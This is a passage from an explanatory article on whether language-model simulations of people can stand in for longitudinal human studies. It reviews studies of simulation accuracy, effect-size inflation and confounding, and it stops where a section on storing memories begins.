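# Can language-model simulations of people replace months-long human studies?

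## Why some questions about people take months, and what a simulation would have to replace

A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly over weeks, months or years. Psychologists, physicians and economists run such studies to study change, such as whether the benefit of a therapy lasts after the sessions stop. Since about 2022, researchers have also been asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer surveys and take part in experiments as if they were people. These simulated participants answer in seconds and cost very little, so some researchers hope they could do work that now needs human participants. So far, researchers have mostly tried them in surveys and short experiments. Longitudinal studies are a harder case because they track how people change during the time between measurements.

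In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied whether people become more attached to a chatbot over a month of regular conversation. They enrolled 2,028 UK adults and had each one talk to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated the chatbot after each conversation, answered questions about attachment every Friday, and filled in wellbeing scales at the start and the end. Each round of measurement is called a wave, and the sequence of one person's measurements is that person's trajectory. As the month went on, people found the friendlier versions less engaging but felt sadder at parting from them. A survey on the first day could not have detected these opposite changes.

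### What repeated measurement adds

A single survey shows how people differ from one another on the day (between-person variation), but not how far each person has moved from their own earlier level (within-person change). Here are invented attachment scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three people over four weekly surveys.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
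| Asha | 20 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 40 |
| Ben | 60 | 45 | 35 | 20 | 40 |
| Carla | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Group mean | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The group mean never moves. Someone who surveyed the group at the start and again at the end, without keeping track of who was who, would find the same mean and even the same three scores (20, 40 and 60), and would conclude that nothing had happened. Yet Asha's attachment has tripled and Ben has lost two thirds of his. To separate the two kinds of variation, statisticians split each score into two parts:

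score of person *i* at wave *t* = average of person *i* + deviation of person *i* at wave *t*

In the table all three averages equal 40, so there is no variation between persons, only within them. Real data are never this tidy, but they can have the same problem. Kirk and colleagues estimated a trajectory for each participant and found that people were moving in different directions, which the averages did not show. A researcher who worries about users like Asha can't find them by looking at the group mean.

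Repeated waves also give the order of events. Heavy chatbot users may turn out to be lonelier than other people, and one survey cannot tell whether loneliness led them to the chatbot or the chatbot made them lonely. With several waves a researcher can at least check which moved first. (Moving first does not prove cause. For that a study needs random assignment, and random assignment with a single measurement at the end would still leave open whether the effect arose on day two or in the last week.)

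Some effects take time to appear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that a relationship between a person and a chatbot needs about a week of regular contact to form, so a one-day experiment would end before there was a relationship to study. The researchers had some participants chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, and others play word games. They then waited until four weeks after the study ended to check who had carried on.

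### Four costs, one of which more participants cannot reduce

Recruitment and pay depend on budget. Kirk and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research volunteers, and paid them £12 an hour plus bonuses. At that rate, twenty conversations of five to ten minutes cost £20 to £40 a person, or very roughly £40,000 to £80,000 for 2,000 people, before the questionnaires, bonuses and any fees. A larger budget also improves precision by paying for more participants. The standard error of a mean, which measures its uncertainty, is σ/√*n*, where σ is the spread of individual scores and *n* is the number of participants, so quadrupling the number of participants halves the standard error.

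Dropout is also partly a budget problem, because a team can recruit extra people to make up for it. In this trial, 1,820 of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation (91.2%) reached the final session, so a team that needs 1,820 finishers can start with 1,996. Extra recruits do not correct the bias that arises when the people who leave differ from those who stay. If bored participants quit, those who remain will look more attached than the original group was. However, bonuses and reminders can keep more of the bored participants in the study, and dropout in this trial did not differ between the versions of the chatbot.

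Elapsed time works differently. The calendar length of a study is roughly

*T* = *R* + *D* + *A*

where *R* is the time for recruiting, *A* the time for analysis, and *D* the period that people must live through before the outcome exists. More staff and more money shorten *R* and *A*. But *D* does not contain *n*. Seventy people observed for 28 days and 1,960 people observed for one day both supply 1,960 person-days of data, and only the seventy ever reach day 28.

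Researchers can partly avoid the wait by recruiting people who have already used the chatbot for one, two or three months and measuring them all this week. This takes less time but more participants. However, the three-month users are the ones who did not quit, and nobody assigned them to the chatbot at random. The method also doesn't work if the chatbot came out last week, because nobody has used it for long enough.

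### The bottleneck argument in AI safety research

AI safety researchers have worried for some time about how slow it is to study people. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that training AI systems to do what humans want requires knowing how well humans answer questions about what they want, and that only experiments on humans can settle this. They noted that people are "slow and expensive relative to computers" and thought the work might take tens of thousands of participants and tens of millions of interactions.

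Those interactions are short, however, and can run side by side, so more money can remove the burden they had in mind. One part of their programme does require waiting. They hoped to train people to judge AI arguments better, and pointed to forecasting, where it took at least a year to learn that a brief training still improved people's predictions one to two years later.

Since then the machine side has become much faster. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small language models. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a benchmark score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had also submitted ideas, the agents' best method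 overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. (The humans could not revise their ideas, so the comparison flatters the agents.)

One of the ten failures was sycophancy, which the benchmarks measured as giving way to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. An agent can score a new training method on that measure many times in a 48-hour run. Learning how a month with a less sycophantic model affects its users requires studying those users for four weeks, which is enough time for fourteen full runs in a row.

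According to the bottleneck argument, the more of the researchers' work AI takes over, the larger the share of a project's time that goes to waiting for participants. Suppose a project needs 20 weeks of researchers' work and 4 weeks of waiting. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the project shrinks from 24 weeks to 6, a fourfold speedup. Even if AI makes the work instantaneous, the project still takes 4 weeks, so the speedup can't exceed sixfold.

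This is an inference, and recent writing on automating alignment research (the part of AI safety concerned with making systems do what people intend) mostly identifies other bottlenecks. Chen and colleagues focus on human researchers' time, which their agents save. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, focuses on the judgement needed to turn vague concerns into precise questions. Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judges make systematic errors. In their account, capabilities researchers get quick feedback because their target is easy to measure, while alignment researchers have to reason from proxies. They mean proxies for how a model will behave, but using first-day liking as a proxy for attachment after a month would raise a similar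 difficulty.

A position paper, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, blames a lack of institutional capacity. It also describes, but disputes, a forecast that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If that forecast were right, elapsed time would matter a good deal, because a four-week trial could run at most 6 to 13 times one after another, with no time left for recruiting or analysis. A study of a year's use could run once at best.

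These authors may well be right about alignment research as a whole, since many of its questions, such as whether a model deceives its testers, don't require exposing users to anything for long. The elapsed-time argument applies to the narrower set of questions where the outcome is something that happens to a person. The closest published argument is about research on online harms. Amy Orben of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell argued in *Science* in 2025 that this research moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account, according to the University of Cambridge.

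The model a study tests may also be out of use by the time the results appear. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records of medical studies and found that the median randomised trial had tested a model released 21 months before publication, against 3 months for the median preprint. They attribute the difference mostly to the choice of model rather than the length of trials, since 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, against 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no more than other designs. That comparison includes only 22 trials, so it cannot rule out some effect of duration, but it suggests that much of the lag is avoidable.

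A study of an old model can remain authoritative about that model, as *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out. In the 40 hand-picked records it audited, the newest model was typically about nine months old at publication. Problems arise when a study's conclusion refers to "AI" in the present tense. Irving and Askell put the thought more hopefully: "The algorithms may change; humans will not."

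Kirk and colleagues ran their month-long chatbot trial between April and June 2025 on Llama-3.1-70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones even then. But they varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship and scored 100 other models on the same trait, so a reader can place a newer model on their scale. The comparison holds only while people respond to a given level of that trait in the same way, and their responses may change as they become more familiar with chatbots. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites interviews with 16 people who had run such trials, and they listed shifting user baselines among the difficulties.

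### Simulated participants, and three claims about them

Simulation appeals to researchers who face these pressures. In Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025), Jacy Anthis, a visiting scholar at Stanford, says that research on human subjects can be slow, expensive and hard to replicate, and that social science needs tools "that can keep pace" with technology and society.

In the basic method, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a researcher gives a language model background characteristics such as age, gender and education, describes an experimental condition, and asks how a person with those characteristics would respond. If the researcher instead supplies one real person's earlier answers or interview transcripts, the result is an individual simulation, which many papers call a digital twin.

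The idea took shape in three papers from 2022 and 2023, all of which used tasks that a human subject could finish in one sitting. Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the backgrounds of real respondents to American election surveys and compared its answers with theirs. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had language models play the subjects of classic experiments, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. The economist John Horton gave GPT-3 well-known choice problems and called the simulated decision-maker *Homo silicus*.

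Replacing human studies with simulations can mean three different things. Simulated participants might match the answers people give now, so that a model given Asha's background returns roughly the score Asha gives this week. They might predict the result of a short experiment, rating a warm chatbot above a cold one by about as much as people do after one conversation. Or they might reproduce change over time, with simulated Asha's score rising from 20 to 60 over four weeks while simulated Ben's falls.

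A simulation can match people's answers at one time without reproducing how those answers change. For example, it could get wave 1 of the table exactly right and then repeat the same answers at every later wave. Its group mean would be correct at all four waves. At wave 4 it would also have the correct spread of scores, but it would be wrong about Asha and Ben by 40 points each. The checks that Hullman and colleagues catalogue, such as whether simulated effects have the right direction and size, mostly apply to present answers and short experiments.

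Those two abilities could replace a survey or an afternoon in the laboratory. But to eliminate the wait *D*, a simulation would have to predict what people will feel on day 28 before that day arrives, possibly for a chatbot that none of them has used.

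## How well simulated people match real ones at a single point in time

Individual simulations allow a strict test, because a researcher can set each simulated answer beside a real person's answer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 American adults, built a simulation of each one and asked the simulations the same survey questions. They have since retitled the paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* and rerun it with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, in place of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The newer version also measures eight ways in which simulated answers go wrong. (Three of the researchers have meanwhile co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.)

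### From a person to a prompt

The researchers recruited a sample that roughly matched the American population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read questions aloud from a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project, a national interview study. The script starts with the story of the participant's life and goes on to work, health, debts, policing and politics. The interviewer added about 80 follow-up questions, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

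Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Of the 1,458 people who finished the first round, 1,052 completed the second.

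The researchers simulate each person by prompting a language model, without retraining it. Suppose Asha had taken part and they want to simulate her view of the death penalty. They send the model an instruction to answer exactly as she would, followed by the transcript of her interview, her answers to other survey questions, and finally the death penalty question with its answer options. The model picks an option, and the researchers check whether Asha picked the same one. They can reuse the transcript for any other question.

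The test would be worthless if the prompt contained the answer, so the researchers removed each question from Asha's survey answers before asking it. For personality questions, they removed every item about the same trait. They also checked all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions, leaving 150. The interview had already practically asked the dropped questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay.

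The interview transcripts still reveal many of the survey answers. In a check on 200 participants, the interview stated the answer to 10.5% of the survey questions and implied it for another 31%. For example, someone who mentions 17 years on disability implies that they have no supervisor at work. For political attitudes, the interview stated or implied only 26% of the answers.

### What the 85% meant

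The share of General Social Survey answers that each method got right looks like this:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

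The five facts are ideology, party, race, gender and age. Early studies usually described simulated participants this way, and here such descriptions gain about one percentage point over giving everyone the most common answer. With GPT-4o, demographic simulations reached only 56.2%, which is worse than giving everyone that answer. For the fine-tuned model, Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download and retrain, on participants' own responses.

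Simulations based on demographics also give very similar answers for different people. In a subset of 200 participants, they agreed with a simulation given no personal information 75% of the time, but with the person they represented only 61% of the time. When the prompt included the person's interview and survey answers, the simulations agreed with that person more often (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

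The widely quoted 85% comes from the 2024 version, and it is easy to misread as the share of answers the simulations got right. That share was 69%. The researchers divided it by test-retest agreement, meaning how often people repeat their own answers when someone asks again later:

normalised accuracy = simulation's agreement with the person / person's agreement with his or her own earlier answers = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

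The division has a good reason behind it. If Ben answers a question differently every time, no simulation can match him reliably, and it should not lose marks for failing. On the same scale, the newer simulations score 0.88 from the interview alone and 0.92 from the interview and survey answers together. (GPT-4o drops to 0.83 on the 150 questions that remained after the screening, so the overlapping questions had probably helped it a little.)

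But every method's score looks high on this scale. Giving everybody the most common answer scores about 0.75 (59.3 / 79.5), even though it uses no knowledge of the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the 20.2-percentage-point gap between the most common answer and people's own retest a simulation closes. Giving the model interview and survey answers closes 13.5 points, or two thirds of the gap, while giving it demographics closes about a twentieth.

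Retest agreement is a useful benchmark for a simulation, but a good enough simulation could exceed it and score above 1.0. If Ben says yes to a question 80% of the time, his answers on two occasions will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A simulation that always says yes will match him 80% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68).

How much a simulation needs to know about a person is unclear. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Olivier Toubia and colleagues built another dataset for such tests, Twin-2K-500, from 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions over three waves. Researchers give a model most of a person's answers and test how well it predicts 88 others, which cover product prices and well-known biases in judgement.

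Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, used it to test whether prompt layout matters. They rewrote each person's answers as a profile of background, ways of deciding and preferences. In tests with 100 respondents and two small models, the profile beat the raw answers by about 1.2 percentage points, mostly because of the pricing questions. When they gave all 17 tasks in the test equal weight, only one of the two models still showed a clear gain. Rearranging the information seems to help much less than collecting it.

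### Personality and money

The personality questionnaire scores people from 1 to 5 on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Simulations based on demographics missed a person's scores by 0.65 points on average, the same error as guessing the sample average for everyone. Using interview and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47. When people took the questionnaire twice, their own scores differed by 0.30.

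The correlation between simulated and real traits rose from 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the retest. Park and colleagues calculated it across the five traits within each person, so a method that does no better than the sample average can still score 0.73 just by reproducing which traits people in general rate highly.

The simulations matched real people less well in the economic games. In one of these, the prisoner's dilemma, two participants each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $6 if both cooperate and $4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the other gets $2. Defecting pays $2 more whatever the other person does, so somebody who cares only about money will defect, but real people often cooperate.

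On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic simulations missed people's choices in the games by 0.27 on average, and simulations given the interview and survey answers missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When people repeated the games, they missed their own earlier choices by only 0.21, so there were consistent differences between people to predict, but the two-hour interviews did not help predict them. The simulated players favored the highest-earning choice more than people did. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer, and it made the simulated players too generous instead of too selfish.

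A likely reason is that the interviews contain very little about such choices. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and the transcripts gave a basis for a guess in only 5.5% of participant-game pairs. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their own values may not show how they act once money or reputation is involved. They propose adding records of observed behaviour to the prompt.

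### Eight distortions

Accuracy on individuals does not guarantee a realistic group. Park and colleagues therefore compared the simulated sample with the human one on eight measures:

| Distortion | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
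| Distance between answer distributions (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Lean towards the highest-earning choice in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

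Richer prompts closed about half the gap on every measure except the last. On all three correlation measures (rows four to six), simulated people show the familiar fault of being too consistent. For example, a simulated conservative holds fewer liberal opinions than a real one, who may well hold several.

The second row shows variance compression, which means that simulated answers vary less than human ones. A standard deviation of 0.70 times the human value gives 0.49 times the human variance, so the simulated answers are missing about half of the variation between people.

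Variance compression, where simulated answers vary less than real ones, can improve accuracy on individuals. If answers follow a bell curve and a model has no information about who gives which answer, always returning the average gives an average error of 0.80 standard deviations. Drawing answers at random with exactly the right spread gives an average error of 1.13. A researcher who picks a simulation for its accuracy on individuals may therefore choose one that makes everybody alike. Using a better model does not guarantee less compression either. GPT-4o was less accurate than Claude Opus 5.5, yet its demographic simulations showed little variance compression.

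Effect-size inflation is the factor by which a simulated treatment effect exceeds the effect in people. Researchers usually express an effect as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average in treatment group − average in control group) / standard deviation

Variance compression inflates *d* by shrinking its denominator. With the spread at 0.70 of its human value, a simulation that got the difference between the groups exactly right would still overstate *d* by a factor of 1.4 (1 / 0.70), far less than 8.2. The 0.70 comes from survey questions, not the experiments, so this is only a rough guide. Most of the inflation must come from the numerator, meaning that simulated people react to the treatment far more strongly than real ones.

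### Predicting the results of experiments

The 8.2 and 4.9 are medians over five experiments that Park and colleagues took from a large replication project. In one, participants imagined being a typist with or without bargaining power and decided whether to offer a client a free sample. In another, participants recalled either stepping into a quarrel between friends or staying out of it, and said how much good that had done. Across the five experiments, the simulated effects correlated strongly with the human ones (0.92 for interview and survey answers together).

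Five data points are a weak basis for a correlation. The original studies also appeared in 2015 to 2017, so they were very likely in the models' training data. The most telling case is a study in which describing a stranger in dehumanised terms had almost no effect on participants' willingness to harm him for money (*d* = 0.04). Simulations built from demographic data showed a clear effect (*d* = 0.23), and those built from survey answers showed one in the opposite direction (*d* = −0.16). Only the simulations that included the interview matched the human result of no significant effect.

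In a larger study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. To predict each effect, they had GPT-4 play the participants in each condition and subtracted one condition's average answer from another's. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation also held for studies that had not been published or posted when the model's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain it.

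Gui and Toubia's *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised 2025) cites a correlation of 0.85 from a 2024 preprint of the study. It also cites Twin-2K-500, in which simulations predicted individuals' answers well in 11 behavioural economics experiments but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

The *Nature* predictions ranked the effects in the right order but overestimated their size. Suppose three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15. The correlation is perfect, and a campaign that wants the best message will pick the right one. But anyone deciding whether that message is worth the money will expect five times its real effect, and a researcher who uses the predictions to choose a sample size will recruit too few people.

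Simulations inflate effects unevenly, so dividing them all by the same number wouldn't correct them. In the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, interview-based simulations raised the quarrel effect from 0.90 to 2.98, a factor of 3.3, and the typist effect from 0.33 to 2.97, a factor of 9. The quarrel effect was almost three times as large as the typist effect in real people, but the two were about equal in the simulations. A researcher can't tell which factor applies without some human results, which is why Hullman and colleagues favour correcting simulations with a human sample.

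Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues also used 15 megastudies, which test many treatments against the same outcome. Across 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudy results are probably harder to predict because the treatments all have the same goal and differ only in how well they achieve it. Across 70 unrelated experiments, by contrast, information about which kinds of treatment tend to work at all helps a model a good deal.

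The team surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. It then used its archives to assess three uses (pilot testing, choosing between interventions, and spotting published effects that need replication) and two risks (bias and misuse). It concluded that language models can augment experiments. All three uses help researchers decide which human study to run next.

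Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, went beyond surveys and tested an OpenAI model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments. Economists run these experiments in ordinary settings such as workplaces and schools, and they can last months or years. The researchers gave the model each experiment's design and three possible conclusions: the true one, its reverse, and a statement that there was no relationship. The model chose correctly 78% of the time. It was almost always right about 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong about 18%, and it was least accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

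Blind guessing would score 33%, but the researchers generally wrote the "no relationship" option as a decoy, so a guesser who noticed this would score about 50%. The model also forecast only the direction of each effect, and it did so from a research plan rather than by simulating participants. For a study of attachment to a chatbot, its forecast might be that attachment grows, with no estimate of how much, when or in whom.

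### Training on past experiments

Most of these results come from models that companies trained to be useful assistants. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained small models on human responses instead. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 American experiments. They used 170 of the experiments for training and the other 40 for testing.

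The study's main measure was how far the simulated answers would have to shift along the response scale to match the human ones. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, its best model scored 0.205 before training, about the same as spreading answers evenly over all the options (0.203). Training lowered the score to 0.151, compared with 0.174 for the much larger GPT-4o. Random resamples of the human data differ from the full data by 0.125, so there is little room for a model to improve beyond that.

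As the model's distributions improved, its accuracy on individuals fell from 72.9% to 69.5% on a score that gives credit for near misses. This is the bell-curve trade-off again, in which answers with a realistic spread are further from individuals' real answers than answers near the average are. Training the model instead to tell one person's answer from another's raised individual accuracy to 74.0% but improved the distributions much less.

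The gains were far larger when the model was trained on part of the same experiment. Training a small model on three quarters of the conditions reduced the distance between its answers and the human answers on the remaining conditions from 0.219 to 0.063, less than the distance for a typical resample of the human data. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models can predict how treatments shift answers but get the baseline answers wrong, and that training on the other conditions supplies the baseline.

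Most treatments change answers only slightly, so a model that had learned how people usually answer the question could score very well while predicting no treatment effect. A match between the simulated and real distributions of answers therefore doesn't show whether the model can predict treatment effects.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

A simulation can predict people's average answers closely and still get a treatment's effect wrong. Suppose people average 50 in the control group and 52 after treatment, an effect of 2 points. A simulation that gives 60 and 62 misses both averages by 10 points but gets the effect exactly right, because equal errors cancel. A simulation that gives 48 and 54 misses each average by only 2 points, but the errors are in opposite directions and add up, so its effect is 6 points, three times the real one. Researchers who compared only the averages would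 choose the second simulation.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested how often this matters, using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. Three language models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and performance on an environmental task. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two ordinary regression models to the same outcomes.

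The language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did, with errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. Their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions', at about 9 points compared with a little over 4. The regressions had the same advantage on both measures, because they had learned from human outcomes in the study and the language models had not. Across countries, the correlation between accuracy on answers and accuracy on effects was just 0.10.

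Li and Ji then imitated a researcher who has no experimental results yet and chooses a prompt by how well it reproduces the control group. For all three models, this method selected a prompt that included answers from similar respondents, but that prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For one model, the error on the environmental task rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that made the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour made the estimates more accurate in eight of nine cases, but the same method would not reliably have selected it.

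The environmental task caused the largest errors. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with doing the task among people, but 0.39 to 0.75 among simulated participants, depending on the prompt. The simulations overstated how closely people's actions follow their opinions. Telling a model that behaviour changes less than attitudes reduced the error for one treatment, made no difference for another and considerably increased it for the third.

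All three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) are small and well behind current models, which might make smaller errors. Validation would still be a problem, because checking that the control group is realistic doesn't show how the errors in the two groups compare.

### Why a simulated experiment may not be an experiment

Random assignment works because people's circumstances and histories are set before the experiment. When a coin toss decides which price a shopper sees, it cannot change her income or what she paid last week. A simulated shopper has no past until the model generates one, and the model may infer it from the price, so shoppers shown different prices may also differ in what they paid last week.

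Gui and Toubia told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer looking at a grocery product at a given price, and asked what the product had cost on the previous visit. When the current price was higher, the model gave a higher past price, higher prices for competing products and a later expiry date. These things go together in ordinary life, since expensive shops charge more for everything, but in an experiment they are confounders, meaning other differences between the groups that could explain the result.

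They then compared demand curves for 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. Among about 1,000 human participants, fewer people bought as the price rose. Simulated purchases first increased with price and then fell. Adding demographic details to the prompt reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Adding competitors' prices created another problem, because it made simulated shoppers consider prices that real shoppers may never look at.

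Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the researcher is varying the price. This would be bad practice with human participants, who may change their behaviour to suit the study's purpose if they know it. With language models it removes the ambiguity, and it improved the results for every model they tried.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that describing a treatment in a prompt can change who the model is simulating, so each group in effect contains different people. It proposes checking for this with a negative control outcome, a question whose answer the treatment cannot affect. In a simulated version of the chatbot trial, a researcher could ask both groups how lonely they were before the trial began. If the simulated users of the warm chatbot say they were lonelier than the other group, the description of the chatbot has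 changed who is being simulated, and that change may explain any difference in attachment.

The paper found such shifts in both surveys and longer simulated interactions, and found that writing the relevant characteristics into the prompt reduced them. Gui and Toubia are warier of that remedy because it draws attention to whatever the prompt mentions. An interview provides thousands of details about a person without singling any of them out, which may partly explain why simulations built from the interview alone inflated effects by a factor of 5.2 rather than 8.2. Nobody has established that explanation, and 5.2 is still a large error.

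### Two weeks in which nothing happened

In nearly all of these tests, people report an opinion, a feeling or an intention within minutes of reading something. Among the tests that simulated individual people, the main exceptions were the economic games, where richer information about a person did not help, and the environmental task, where the errors were largest. These exceptions matter for longitudinal studies, which often measure what people do, such as whether they go back to a chatbot four weeks after a trial has ended.

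The retest is the only part of Park and colleagues' study that measures people over time. Participants changed about one answer in five over two weeks, with no treatment in between. Some had presumably changed their minds, while others had misread a question or wavered between two neighbouring options, and a single retest cannot distinguish these cases. The researchers consider two weeks too short for many of the attitudes to change, so the retest is a reasonable measure of stability but provides little information about change.

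When the simulated answers were also scored against the second round, accuracy with interview and survey answers fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. Copying each person's answer from the first round would have scored 79.5%. This is not a criticism of the simulations, which did not have that answer to copy. But a researcher running a longitudinal study already has the first-round answers, so a simulation needs to be more accurate than assuming that nobody changes. That assumption works well when most people stay the same, but it fails for anyone who changes as much as Asha.

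## How elapsed time is represented in a simulation

To predict better than the assumption that nobody changes, a simulation needs some way for the first three weeks of a study to affect the fourth. Experience affects people whether or not anybody writes it down. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. These stay the same while researchers use the model, so it retains nothing from an exchange after answering a prompt. If a researcher questions simulated Asha in week 1 and again in week 4, her answers can differ only because the prompts differ or because the model picks its words partly at random.

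Researchers could retrain the model between waves, but they rarely do. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, reviewed 74 studies of simulated people and societies. They report that most simulations use a fixed model and supply the character, the goals and any memories in the prompt. The simulation therefore has to carry what happened to Asha in weeks 2 and 3 into week 4 as text, or as a number that other software stores.

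### Telling the model that weeks have passed

The simplest method adds a sentence to the prompt: four weeks have gone by, and Asha has talked to the chatbot every weekday. Her background goes in as well, and perhaps her answers from wave 1. Nothing carries over from weeks 2 and 3, because nobody simulated them. The model has to guess in one step what a month of chatting does to somebody like Asha, using whatever it learned about such people in training. The added sentence can also change who the model is simulating, as described treatments do in simulated experiments. (The next section covers how well these date prompts work.)

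If the researcher asks for wave 2 and wave 3 in separate prompts, the model also can't see its earlier answers, so Asha's score may jump to 55 and fall back to 30 for no reason. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project by the lead researcher of the interview study, gives a small example. If a researcher describes a student called Klaus to a model, states the time and asks what he should do, the model has him eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 pm, although each lunch is sensible for the time of day.

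### Feeding back a growing record

Klaus would eat only one lunch if the prompt included the fact that he had already eaten. The second method therefore puts every earlier session into the prompt word for word, so the prompt for simulated Asha's twentieth conversation includes the first nineteen.

For a month of short chats, the length is manageable. If each of twenty sessions adds 1,000 words, the last one starts with a record of 19,000 words, which current models can read in one go. But the model rereads the record every time, so the total grows with the square of the number of sessions:

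words reread = *L* × *T*(*T* − 1) / 2

where *L* is the length of a session and *T* the number of sessions. Twenty sessions mean 190,000 words of rereading for each simulated person, and a year of daily sessions means 66 million.

A more serious problem is that the record contains only the sessions. Between them, real Asha had weekends, colleagues and perhaps a bad cold, any of which could affect how much she wants to talk to a chatbot. In the record, Monday's session directly follows Friday's, and only the dates distinguish a gap of three days from a gap of three months. Simulated Asha also has perfect recall. At wave 4 the model can read the exact score she gave at wave 1 and repeat it, which real participants usually can't do.

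Errors carry over too. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with matched human participants and found that every model got people's starting opinions wrong. Without the real starting opinions, the models also produced changes of opinion that differed significantly from human ones. The paper gives the name "simulation drift" to the way such errors may compound as a simulation continues. Taillandier and colleagues describe the spread of errors with an equation whose simplest version is

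error at next wave = *g* × error at this wave + new error

Suppose each wave adds 3 points of error and carries over 80% of the previous wave's error (*g* = 0.8). The error grows from 3 points at wave 1 to about 9 at wave 4 and levels off at 15. If *g* is 1.1, it grows without limit. Error that levels off is harder to notice, because the simulated answers look stable even though they are wrong. Starting from real wave-1 answers removes the initial error but not the errors that later waves add.

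### Storing and retrieving memories

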